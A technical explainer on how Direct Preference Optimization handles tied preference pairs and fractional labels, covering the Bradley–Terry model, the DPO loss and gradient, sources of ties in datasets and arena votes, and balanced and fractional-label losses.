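# Ties and Fractional Labels in Direct Preference Optimization

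## Preference pairs, the Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label naming the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established procedure for fitting a language model to people's judgments. DPO assumes that every pair has a winner, although many pairs are ties.

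Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises. One response reads, "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, and the gluten traps the gas in bubbles." Another reads, "Gluten traps bubbles of carbon dioxide, which the yeast in the dough releases as it feeds on sugars." Both are correct, contain the same facts, and are about the same length. If the annotation tool has no option for a tie, the annotator must still choose one. Whoever prepares the training data then has to decide whether the model should learn anything from this pair and, if so, what.

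Two responses to the same prompt form a tied pair if a judge finds them equally good or too close to separate, and a clear pair if the judge finds one better. How a tied pair affects training depends on the exact form of the DPO loss, which comes from a statistical model called the Bradley–Terry model.

### From two responses to a probability

A preference dataset is a list of comparisons, each usually written as a prompt x, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. Either a human judge or an automatic quality score may determine the winner. The label is binary and must name a winner. The entry doesn't record how much better the winner was or how many judges agreed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the original formulation of DPO needs pairs with an unambiguous winner.

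To learn from such a list, one needs a rule that connects the quality of two responses with the chance that a judge prefers one of them. RLHF and DPO both use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Elo ratings in chess rest on the same model with a different scale. It gives each item a positive strength λ and sets

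P(first beats second) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂).

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. For language models it is convenient to write each strength as λ = eʳ, where the reward r can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by λ₁ then gives

P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂).

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.88 at z = 2 and about 0.12 at z = −2. The last two values add up to one because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) for every z.

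The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to both leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

### Replacing the reward with the policy

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as having three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of good responses. They then train a reward model, a separate network that maps a prompt and a response to a number r, by maximizing the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the recorded verdicts. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, called the policy in this setting, so that its responses earn high rewards.

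A reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that chases it without restraint can drift far from sensible text. The last phase therefore includes a penalty for departing from the reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the result of the first phase. The objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. A larger β penalises this divergence more heavily.

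This objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. Fix one prompt, and write π(y) for the probability of response y under the policy and π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference policy. The objective is the sum, over all possible responses, of

π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

The reward can go inside the logarithm, because r(y) = β log e^(r(y)/β). The bracket then becomes

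−β log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) ] ).

The inner denominator is positive for every response, but over all responses it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, which the literature calls Z, turns it into a proper probability distribution q:

q(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

With this substitution, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π, q). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and q are equal, so the best policy is q, which is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

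In a toy example where a prompt has only three possible responses and β = 1, the value of Z is 2.793.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability under q | β log(q / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. At β = 10, the probability of response C would rise only from 0.20 to about 0.23, while at β = 0.1 it would rise above 0.999.

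The last column of the table reproduces the rewards, except that every entry is too low by the same 1.027. That constant is β log Z. In general,

r(y) = β log( q(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, since the sum runs over every text the model could write. But Z depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same β log Z term. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards, so this term cancels.

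DPO turns this relation around. Instead of estimating a reward and then looking for the best policy, it treats the policy in training as already the best one for some reward, and computes that implied reward from the policy's own probabilities. The difference between the two implied rewards is the reward margin:

d = β log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ).

A positive d means that the labelled winner is more probable relative to the loser under the policy than under the reference policy. The loser may still be the more probable of the two. If the reference policy strongly favoured the loser, the trained policy can have a positive margin while still favouring the loser, but less strongly.

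At β = 0.1, a margin of d = 2 requires the odds between winner and loser to change by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. At β = 1, the factor is only e², or about 7.4. Small changes per token can produce the larger factor, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time). With two responses of 100 tokens each and β = 0.1, the margin reaches 2 when every token of the winner has become about 10% more probable and every token of the loser about 10% less.

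Chen and colleagues point out that the formula for d follows from the reward objective with its KL penalty, and that the Bradley–Terry model enters only afterwards, to convert d into a probability. This matters for ties because a different preference model can replace Bradley–Terry at that step without changing the rest of DPO.

### The loss and its gradient

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy gives the recorded verdict a probability of σ(d). Training by maximum likelihood means making such probabilities as high as possible across the dataset, which is the same as minimising the average of

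loss = −log σ(d).

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF, because it removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. During training, the policy only has to assign probabilities to responses already in the dataset, so it does not need to generate text.

The strength of a pair's effect on the policy depends on the slope of the loss. The derivative of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so the derivative of −log σ(d) with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)), or −σ(−d).

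| Reward margin d | Probability of the labelled winner | Loss | Gradient with respect to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | −0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |

Training moves against the gradient, so a negative derivative pushes d up. The push is strong when the policy disagrees with the label (d = −2) and weak when it agrees by a wide margin (d = 2). The gradient with respect to the model's parameters is this derivative times the gradient of d, which is β[∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)]. Each update therefore pushes the winner's log-probability up relative to the loser's, with weight βσ(−d).

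The gradient shrinks as the margin d grows but never reaches zero, so no finite margin minimises the loss on a single pair, however similar its two responses are. In practice the margin stops growing because training ends, or because gradients from other pairs move the same parameters in other directions.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every pair begins at d = 0, with a loss of 0.693 and a gradient of −0.5. If the annotator happened to choose the first bread answer, that pair begins with the same gradient as a pair in which one answer was right and the other was nonsense. The label never shows how close the two responses are in quality, and the margin carries no information about this until training has changed the policy.

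According to Morimura and colleagues, this dependence on the label can do harm in two ways. The update may make a good response less likely because someone marked it as the loser, or make a poor one more likely because it was marked as the winner. They think the first problem is probably minor, since a language model has many other good responses. The second worries them more because probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of a poor response lowers the probability of others. If that argument holds, forcing a winner between two equally bad answers should be more harmful than forcing one between the two bread answers. Their experiments support the general concern, since DPO was more sensitive than RLHF to the quality of the texts in the dataset, but they did not test tied pairs.

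### No probability left for a tie

The Bradley–Terry model gives ties no probability, because its two outcomes have probabilities σ(d) and σ(−d), which sum to 1 for every margin d. At d = 0, each response wins with probability 0.5, which describes an even split between wins rather than a tie. For example, if ten annotators compare the bread answers and split five to five, the model fits their labels well with d = 0. If all ten instead report that they see no difference, the model gives that result a probability of zero at every margin.

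The Bradley–Terry model gives a tie zero probability, so the tie's loss, −log 0, is infinite whatever the policy does, and training cannot reduce it. Using DPO on a tie therefore requires changing the dataset, the label or the preference model.

The simplest option is to drop tied pairs and train only on clear ones. Chen and colleagues find that this is common practice, including among the developers of the Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. A second option is to keep the pair and label one of the two equal responses as the winner. A third is to use a fractional label, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that the first response wins, so a tie is labeled 0.5. A fourth is to replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that treats a tie as a third outcome with its own probability, as Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 and Davidson in 1970.

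## Where tie labels come from and what they mean

Before choosing among these options, a developer needs to know what a tie label records. An annotator may have marked the pair as a tie, two automatic scores may have been equal, or a panel's votes may have split evenly. The label looks the same in every case, but the policy should learn a reward margin of zero for only some of these ties.

### How ties get into the data

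Many ties in DPO datasets are not labelled as ties. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses. The prompt asks what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. Both responses answer ballet and describe her as a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet in London. The first uses one sentence and adds a line stating 95% confidence, while the second uses two sentences. GPT-4 gave each of them 8.5. The binarized version of the dataset, which developers commonly use for DPO, nevertheless stores the first response as the winner and the second as the loser. Training on that pair with the ordinary DPO loss would favour the first response, although the two differ only in phrasing and in the statement of confidence.

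Tied scores are common in UltraFeedback. The dataset has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which gives six possible pairs per prompt and about 383,000 pairs in total. Guo and colleagues found identical scores in 17.0% of these pairs and in 12.1% of the pairs in the binarized version.

Two responses with the same total score can still differ in quality. The UltraFeedback score is a weighted combination of several ratings, including helpfulness, truthfulness and how well a response's stated confidence matches its accuracy. With equal weights, a response rated 9 for helpfulness and 7 for truthfulness ties with one rated 7 and 9, although the first is more helpful and the second is more truthful. Treating such a pair as equal makes sense only if the developer is willing to trade truthfulness for helpfulness at the rate the weights imply.

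A model judge can also declare a tie directly. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) includes a judging prompt that asks for the identifier of the better output, or the letter C if the two are equally good or bad, so C can mean two excellent answers or two useless ones. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models, has separate buttons for these cases but none for "I can't tell". The visitor writes a prompt, reads both responses and presses one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad.

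Developers can also construct ties from an automatic metric. For their translation experiments, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each source sentence and scored them with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference. The best and worst translations formed the clear pair, and the two non-identical translations with the closest scores formed the tied pair. Since 32 translations make 496 pairs, the smallest gap in score will usually be tiny. But the procedure sets no upper limit on that gap, and it produces one tied pair for every sentence even when no two translations are equivalent. These pairs are near-ties according to BLEURT, but a bilingual reader might still prefer one of the two.

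Tasks with checkable answers produce many ties. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and a program checks the final answers. If six are correct, 12 of the 28 possible pairs contain one correct and one incorrect solution. The other 16 pairs are ties, 15 between correct solutions and 1 between incorrect ones. The share of ties grows further as the model gets better at the problem. Because the program checks only the final answer, a clear derivation ties with a muddled one that reaches the same number.

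### What arena draws indicate

Ties are common when people vote freely. Guo and colleagues found 29.4% ties in one public collection of Chatbot Arena conversations. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly 30–40% ties in each of three later collections, which together hold about 160,000 comparisons of text, search and vision models.

Arena rankings usually treat a draw as in chess, as evidence that the two players are about equally strong. After a draw, a rating system such as Elo moves the two models' ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues tested whether this helps by going through the votes in chronological order and predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. When they skipped the updates for draws, prediction accuracy rose by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the predictions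 still had to cover draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so having fewer updates doesn't explain the gain. The improvement is small, but it suggests that draws are not good evidence of two models' relative strength.

A prompt's difficulty and subjectivity predicted draws better than the gap between the two models' ratings did. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts on both qualities from 0 to 5. Draws were about 37% more likely on the prompts rated easiest and 35% more likely on those rated most objective. The gap between the models' ratings had almost no effect, except that draws were slightly rarer in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps.

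Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a stronger connection between ties and closeness. Lee took pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes (votes that name a winner) and measured how far the winning model's share of those votes was from 50%. This vote margin describes a pair of models and is separate from the reward margin d. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all the pairs and 21.1% among those with a vote margin of at most 10 percentage points. The correlation between tie rate and vote margin was −0.575.

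Part of the difference may come from the unit of analysis. Lee compared average tie rates across pairs of models, while Tang and colleagues looked at individual votes, where the prompt can have more influence. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the tie rate nearly doubles for close models, Tang and colleagues should also have seen an increase when they grouped votes by rating gap. The two analyses used different data and different measures of closeness, and Lee's sample was small. The main analysis covers 34 pairs of models, only six of which had a vote margin of 10 points or less. Lee also doesn't specify whether a "both bad" vote on Chatbot Arena counts as a tie. If those votes were excluded, that might help explain why the median of 11.4% is so far below the 29.4% that Guo and colleagues counted. The 21.1% figure is best treated as approximate.

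A DPO preference pair compares two responses rather than two models. When a strong model and a weak one both name the capital of France correctly, the draw is weak evidence of how the models compare, but good evidence that the responses are equally good. The findings of Tang and colleagues are therefore compatible with treating an arena draw as a tied pair, though they count against assuming that two responses are tied because their models have similar ratings.

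Analysts who use the Bradley–Terry model to rank models from arena votes also have to decide how to encode ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compares several statistical models on Arena data, including a Bradley–Terry version that counts each tie as half a win and half a loss and another that leaves ties out. Suppose model A receives 500 votes, model B receives 300, and 200 visitors choose a tie. A wins 62.5% of the votes if ties are left out and 60% if they count as half-votes. Counting ties as half-votes multiplies the percentage-point margin between the two models by the share of votes that are not ties, which is 0.8 here.

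Lee measured the effect on the Arena data and added a pessimistic encoding, which counts every tie against one fixed member of the pair. The results below are for the 10th percentile, so only one pair of models in ten had a smaller margin.

| Encoding of ties | Vote margin at the 10th percentile | Votes needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.133 | 186 |
| Half a vote to each model | 0.105 | 300 |
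| Counted against one model | 0.093 | 385 |

The last column gives the number of votes needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. These counts are uncertain. Lee's main analysis also drops ties but puts the 10th-percentile margin at 0.082. The paper's own approximation, 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, gives about 149 votes for the first row and 239 for the second. The ratio between these two rows is about 1.6 with either set of counts. Dropping ties overstates how decisive the visitors were.

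### Four meanings of one label

When the reward margin d is zero, the policy gives the same odds between two responses as the reference policy, even if those odds are five to one. So a loss that pushes d to zero on a tied pair trains the policy to keep the reference odds for that pair.

This is the right lesson when the two responses are equal in quality, as the two bread answers are, because the verdict doesn't justify changing the odds. When both responses are equally bad, zero is still the correct margin, but it omits the more useful information that both are bad. A loss that depends only on the difference d cannot teach the policy to avoid both responses. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) addresses the corresponding problem in Arena rankings by adding a fictitious "bad" model with a score of zero, so that the probability of a "both bad" vote rises when both real models have low scores. DPO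 has no such fixed score, but a developer who wants the policy to avoid both responses can pair each with a better one.

Some ties occur because the real difference is too small to notice. According to Chen and colleagues, Rao and Kupper based their 1967 model on the idea that judges declare a tie when they can't perceive a difference. For example, a reward difference of 0.1 gives the better response a win probability of only 52.5% under the Bradley–Terry model. By Lee's approximation, detecting this reliably would take about 4,200 independent votes. Treating 0.1 as zero does little harm for a single pair, but the error matters more if many pairs share it. If the slightly better response usually has fewer grammatical mistakes, thousands of zero margins would train the policy not to prefer responses with fewer mistakes.

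A tie from an unsure annotator is mainly information about the annotator. Someone without the necessary mathematics may call two proofs equal when one contains a fatal error. The true difference in quality is large, so a loss that pulls the margin to zero would work against what the policy had learned about correct proofs from other examples. Dropping the pair would avoid this, and sending it to a competent judge, if one is available, would be better still. But if annotators had only a tie button, the dataset doesn't record which ties came from ignorance.

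The remaining case is a panel whose members have firm and opposite preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 diverged. When they required strong preferences in both directions, the shares were 11% and 15%. Not all of these pairs are even splits, since a three-to-one vote also counts as divergence.

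Annotators mostly disagreed for reasons other than carelessness. Zhang and colleagues examined samples by hand and found that the preferred level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the relevant factors in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Sensible people could prefer either response. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and Zhang and colleagues note that annotators can miss an error or judge its importance differently. In some split panels, therefore, one group may be right and the other may have overlooked something.

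If a panel of four splits two to two, a margin of d = 0 fits the votes. Zhang and colleagues would accept this, since they think a reward model should treat a pair that divides annotators as a tie, or at least give the preferred response a smaller advantage. Zero correctly describes the average annotator, but it is a more doubtful training goal because it keeps the reference policy's existing balance between the two responses. If the disagreement reflects a difference between users that the prompt reveals, such as their level of expertise, the margin should be positive for some prompts and negative for others. If the developer already has a rule for contested cases, such as asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous, that rule should decide the winner regardless of the panel's vote.

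Automatic judges often choose a winner despite such disagreements. Zhang and colleagues gave a model judge the prompt used for Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark, and recorded how often it chose a winner. On MultiPref, it chose one for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which the annotators agreed about the winner. On HelpSteer2, the rates were 57.3% and 64.6%. When most annotators had called a pair a tie, the judge still chose a winner in 42.6% of cases on MultiPref and 51.9% on HelpSteer2. Such a judge will produce a dataset with fewer ties than people would report, and will label many contested pairs as clear preferences.

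A small gap between reward-model scores is also an unreliable sign that a panel would disagree about a pair. Zhang and colleagues used small gaps to identify pairs on which people strongly disagree, and measured success by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reward models that give each response a single score reached only 0.40 to 0.49. Zhang and colleagues' own models, which predict a distribution of scores, reached 0.58 to 0.65, which is still far from reliable. A developer who labels pairs as tied because their reward scores are close therefore has little reason to think that people firmly disagree on those pairs.

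### Discarding close pairs

Training recipes published in 2024 mostly kept close pairs out of the data, so these questions seldom arose. Chen and colleagues quote two examples. For the DPO stage of Llama 3, Meta kept pairs in which annotators had marked the chosen response as better or significantly better, and discarded pairs with similar responses. The Qwen2 developers sampled several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the most and least preferred, so close pairs never formed. Some datasets are also filtered before release. Zhang and colleagues point out that the public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples on which annotators disagreed strongly, so they had to obtain the individual annotations to study those samples.

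Chen and colleagues consider discarding ties wasteful because the judgments were expensive to collect. The argument applies better to Llama 3 than to Qwen2. Human annotators had already compared the pairs that Meta's developers discarded, whereas a reward model can score more responses with little compute. Discarding also treats all four meanings of a tie alike. It removes proofs that an annotator couldn't follow, which is probably an improvement, but it also removes equally good answers that might have taught the policy that a difference in wording doesn't matter.

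## Training on ties with the ordinary DPO loss

A developer can train on tied pairs with the ordinary DPO loss if each pair has a binary label. The developer can name one response the winner, choose the winner of each pair by coin toss, or include each pair twice, once in each order. These labeling methods lead the policy toward different margins.

A tied pair has no true winner, so for these pairs let d be the reward margin of the first response over the second. The loss is −log σ(d) if the first response is labeled the winner and −log σ(−d) if the second is.

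### A fixed winner

The binarized UltraFeedback dataset stores the first of the two equally scored ballet answers as the winner. The loss on this pair, −log σ(d), has the gradient −σ(−d), so training increases d at every margin. Guo and colleagues point out that DPO still updates at a margin of zero, which makes the supposed loser less likely and may discard valuable information.

As with a clear pair, no finite margin d minimises this loss. Suppose that training could move d directly and that each step raised it by σ(−d). Starting from zero, d would reach about 2.3 after 10 steps, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2.3 means that training has changed the odds between two equally good answers by a factor of nearly ten billion.

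In a real policy, all pairs share the same parameters, so the effect of one arbitrary label depends on the others. The stored winner of the ballet pair ends with a statement of confidence. If the tie-breaking rule often picked such answers, their updates would add up and the policy would learn to state its confidence. The updates would largely cancel if the winners had nothing in common.

Chen and colleagues' translation experiments look more like the second case. They labeled the translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score the winner of each tied pair, and trained on equal numbers of clear and tied pairs. During training, the average margin rose on the clear pairs but stayed near zero on the tied ones. Yet the loss on the tied pairs rose, which suggests that their individual margins had spread out in both directions. For example, if half the margins are 2 and half are −2, the average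 margin is zero, but the average loss is 1.127 instead of the initial 0.693.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which response in a tied pair they named as the winner, using TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries. They trained a DPO model on all the data, then treated the pair with the smallest margin under that model as the tied pair for each prompt. An automatic judge preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones in 58.6% of 256 comparisons when they trained with the recorded winners, and in 60.9% when they swapped winner and loser in every tied pair. The difference is six summaries, too few to separate from chance, so the recorded order of these pairs held little useful information. Both runs used a fixed winner, however, so the test can't show whether balanced labels would have done better.

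### Labels that favour neither response

Entering the pair in both orders and averaging the two losses gives the balanced loss:

balanced loss = −½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ].

The first term contributes −½σ(−d) to the gradient and the second contributes ½σ(d). Since σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d), their sum is

σ(d) − ½ = ½ tanh(d/2),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero at d = 0. The gradient is negative when d is negative and positive when d is positive. Training therefore raises negative margins and lowers positive ones. The minimum is at d = 0, where the loss is log 2, or 0.693.

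| Reward margin d | Gradient, first response always the winner | Gradient, both orders | Balanced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.881 | −0.381 | 1.127 |
| 0 | −0.500 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | −0.378 | 0.122 | 0.724 |
| 2 | −0.119 | 0.381 | 1.127 |
| 5 | −0.007 | 0.493 | 2.507 |

The balanced loss pushes the margin d toward zero. Near zero, its gradient is about d/4, so the push is roughly proportional to the margin. At larger margins the gradient levels off, and its magnitude never exceeds ½. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) derive the same gradient in *Selective Tie Learning* for log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, apart from a normalising term. For such a policy, a balanced tie changes only the weights of features in which the two responses differ.

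A balanced tie has no effect at the start of training, when every margin is zero. It starts to affect training once other pairs have moved its margin away from zero. If the dataset contained only ties, each in both orders, the policy would not change.

In every row of the table, the two gradients differ by 0.5. The same relation holds between the losses:

−log σ(d) = balanced loss − d/2.

A fixed label therefore combines the restoring force with a constant push of one half toward the named winner. If the arbitrarily chosen winners have nothing in common, the constant pushes tend to cancel across the dataset, while the restoring forces remain. This may be why the average margin on tied pairs stayed near zero in the translation experiments, even though every tied pair had a fixed winner.

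### One coin toss per pair

Choosing the winner of a tie by coin toss produces the balanced loss on average, because each of the two possible losses has probability one half. Any single toss still adds the constant push of 0.5 in one direction or the other, while the restoring force at d = 0.2 is only 0.05. The noise averages out over many ties that differ in the same way, such as pairs of a longer and a shorter answer. But even over 100 such ties, the standard deviation of the average push is still 0.05, as large as the restoring force.

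Using both orders removes this noise. It adds almost no computation, since reversing the pair only changes d to −d and the model doesn't have to evaluate the responses again. A developer who stores the two orders as separate entries should halve the weight of each, or the tie will count twice.

Repeated passes through the data create a more serious problem. On the first pass, the policy has not yet trained on the pair's label, so the coin toss is independent of the current margin and the expected update is the same as under the balanced loss. By the second pass, the policy has moved toward the randomly chosen winner, and the same label pushes it further in that direction. A model flexible enough to treat each pair separately can memorise all the arbitrary winners and bring the loss on the tied pairs close to zero. Memorising winners can't bring the balanced loss below its minimum of 0.693.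 Tossing a new coin on every pass would also prevent the problem.

Moya and colleagues toss a coin once for each tie and keep the result, but two of their three kinds of model have little chance to memorise the results. Their language models train on each pair only once. Their log-linear model trains to the minimum of its loss, but its 20 parameters are far too few to memorise hundreds of coin tosses.

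Their small neural network is a better test. It has about 19,000 parameters, and they trained it with 20 passes through 5,000 clear pairs and up to 2,000 ties before a final round of optimisation. Adding ties still made it less sensitive to irrelevant features, so any memorisation did not cancel the benefit. The training also penalised large weights, which discourages memorisation. Moya and colleagues didn't train the network on both orders for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much memorisation may have reduced the benefit.

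### The policy that perfect training would reach

Many close pairs are not exact ties, and judges may lean slightly toward one response. Let γ be the true probability that a judge prefers the first response. If many judges label the pair, a share γ of the labels will name the first response and the rest will name the second. The average loss is then

−γ log σ(d) − (1 − γ) log σ(−d).

Its derivative is σ(d) − γ, so the minimum lies where σ(d) = γ, which means

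d = log( γ / (1 − γ) ).

By definition, d is also β times the change in the log-odds between the two responses, relative to the reference policy. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the odds under the ideal policy, π*:

π*(first) / π*(second) = [ π_ref(first) / π_ref(second) ] × ( γ / (1 − γ) )^(1/β).

Angelica Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove this result for both RLHF and DPO in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. (Jinghong Chen is the first author of the translation experiments.) When β is small, the exponent 1/β makes the ideal odds very sensitive to small preferences.

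| True preference γ | Ideal margin d | Factor on the reference odds, β = 1 | Factor on the reference odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.201 | 1.22 | 7.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.405 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 0.90 | 2.197 | 9 | 3.5 billion |

As γ approaches 1, the ideal odds approach infinity. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against confusing this case with a pair that only one person has labelled, because a single vote for the first response is a poor estimate of γ. Repeated training on one fixed label conflates the two cases, since the loss has the same minimum as if every possible judge preferred the first response, even when the true γ is 0.5.

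Real training can end far from the ideal policy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured how often a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. For two publicly available DPO models, the rate was 42% on a dataset with several votes per pair, while the formula predicted a median of 99% across a range of β values. Preferred responses are often longer, which lowers their probability, but correcting for length raised the measured rates only to 53% and 54%.

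These failures arose largely because DPO rarely reversed the reference policy's ranking of two responses. A tie doesn't require a reversal, since training starts at the tie's ideal margin. The gap between ideal and actual policies therefore matters less for ties than for clear pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly.

### What a zero margin preserves

At γ = 0.5, the factor on the reference odds is 1 for every value of β, so the ideal policy keeps those odds rather than making the two responses equally likely. Suppose the reference policy assigns a probability of 0.40 to the first bread answer and 0.10 to the second. Whole responses normally have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter here. The table compares the reference policy with two other policies at β = 0.1.

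| Policy | First answer | Second answer | All other responses | Odds | Reward margin d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4 to 1 | 0 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | −0.139 |
| Both answers less likely | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 4 to 1 | 0 |

The policy with equal probabilities has a negative margin, because it favours the second answer more than the reference policy does. The balanced loss has a gradient of −0.035 at that margin, so it pushes the policy back toward odds of four to one.

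Keeping uneven odds between equally good answers is reasonable because the odds depend on more than quality. A longer response usually has a much lower probability than a shorter one, simply because it contains more tokens. A loss that pushed the two probabilities to be equal would have to offset this difference, which is unrelated to the judge's verdict.

Chen and colleagues use the ideal-policy formula to explain why tied pairs regularise training, keeping the trained policy closer to the reference policy. If γ is 0.5 for every tied pair, the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's probability ratio between the two responses in each such pair. In their Chinese-to-English experiment at β = 0.7, adding the tied pairs reduced the KL divergence from 44.1 to 13.3 but also lowered translation quality. The effect was weaker in the summarisation experiment, where only about one pair in eight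 was tied.

This regularisation is incomplete. In the last row of the table, both answers have lost 90% of their probability, but the odds between them are unchanged, so the margin is still zero. The loss on the tied pair is therefore the same as at the start, even though the KL divergence from the reference policy is now 0.49.

A balanced tie does not cause such a fall, because its gradient is zero at d = 0, but it doesn't prevent one either. Updates from other pairs can make both answers less likely by lowering the probability of a style or vocabulary that the two share. To keep both answers likely, a developer needs to add a loss term that rewards their absolute probabilities, such as an ordinary fine-tuning loss on both answers.

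### Margins without a reference policy

A zero margin has a different meaning in methods that drop the reference policy, such as SimPO. Chen and colleagues note that SimPO also normalises for length. Its margin compares the two responses' average log-probability per token, so a zero margin means that their length-normalised likelihoods are equal.

Suppose a model begins with an average log-probability of −1.0 per token on a 40-token answer and −1.2 on an equally good 60-token answer. In DPO, the margin starts at zero, so a balanced tie initially has no effect. With SimPO's margin, the same tie would immediately push the two averages closer together, even if no other pair had changed the model.

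If both averages reached −1.1, the total log-probabilities would be −44 and −66, and the model would still be about 3.6 billion times as likely to generate the shorter answer as the longer one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues caution that it is unclear how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood, so equality on this measure doesn't mean that users would see the two answers equally often. Balanced ties in such a loss would also no longer keep the policy near its starting point, because the margin doesn't depend on the starting odds.

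## Fractional labels in the loss

The balanced loss gives each order of a tied pair a weight of one half. Unequal weights can express a preference that lies between a tie and a certain win. If 70% of judges prefer the first response, a developer can set p = 0.7, giving a weight of 0.7 to the order that ranks the first response higher and 0.3 to the reverse order. A binary label is p = 1 or p = 0.

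### Where the fractions come from

The most direct source of fractional labels is a vote, but a panel of four can produce only five fractions, and small panels are often unanimous by chance. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, warn that if 80% of people prefer a response, a handful of votes may still put the estimate at 100%. With four independent judges, this happens 41% of the time. According to *Judging with Confidence* (2025), most preference datasets have too few votes per pair for reliable estimates, so its experiments use ten judgments from the model Gemini 2.5 Flash for each test pair. Even ten independent votes leave a standard error of about 0.13 when the true share is 0.8.

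A model judge can also supply the fraction. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three methods: asking the judge for a verdict many times and averaging the results, asking it for a number, or reading off the probabilities it assigns to the two possible verdicts. A reward model's scores also give a fraction, through the Bradley–Terry formula σ(r₁ − r₂).

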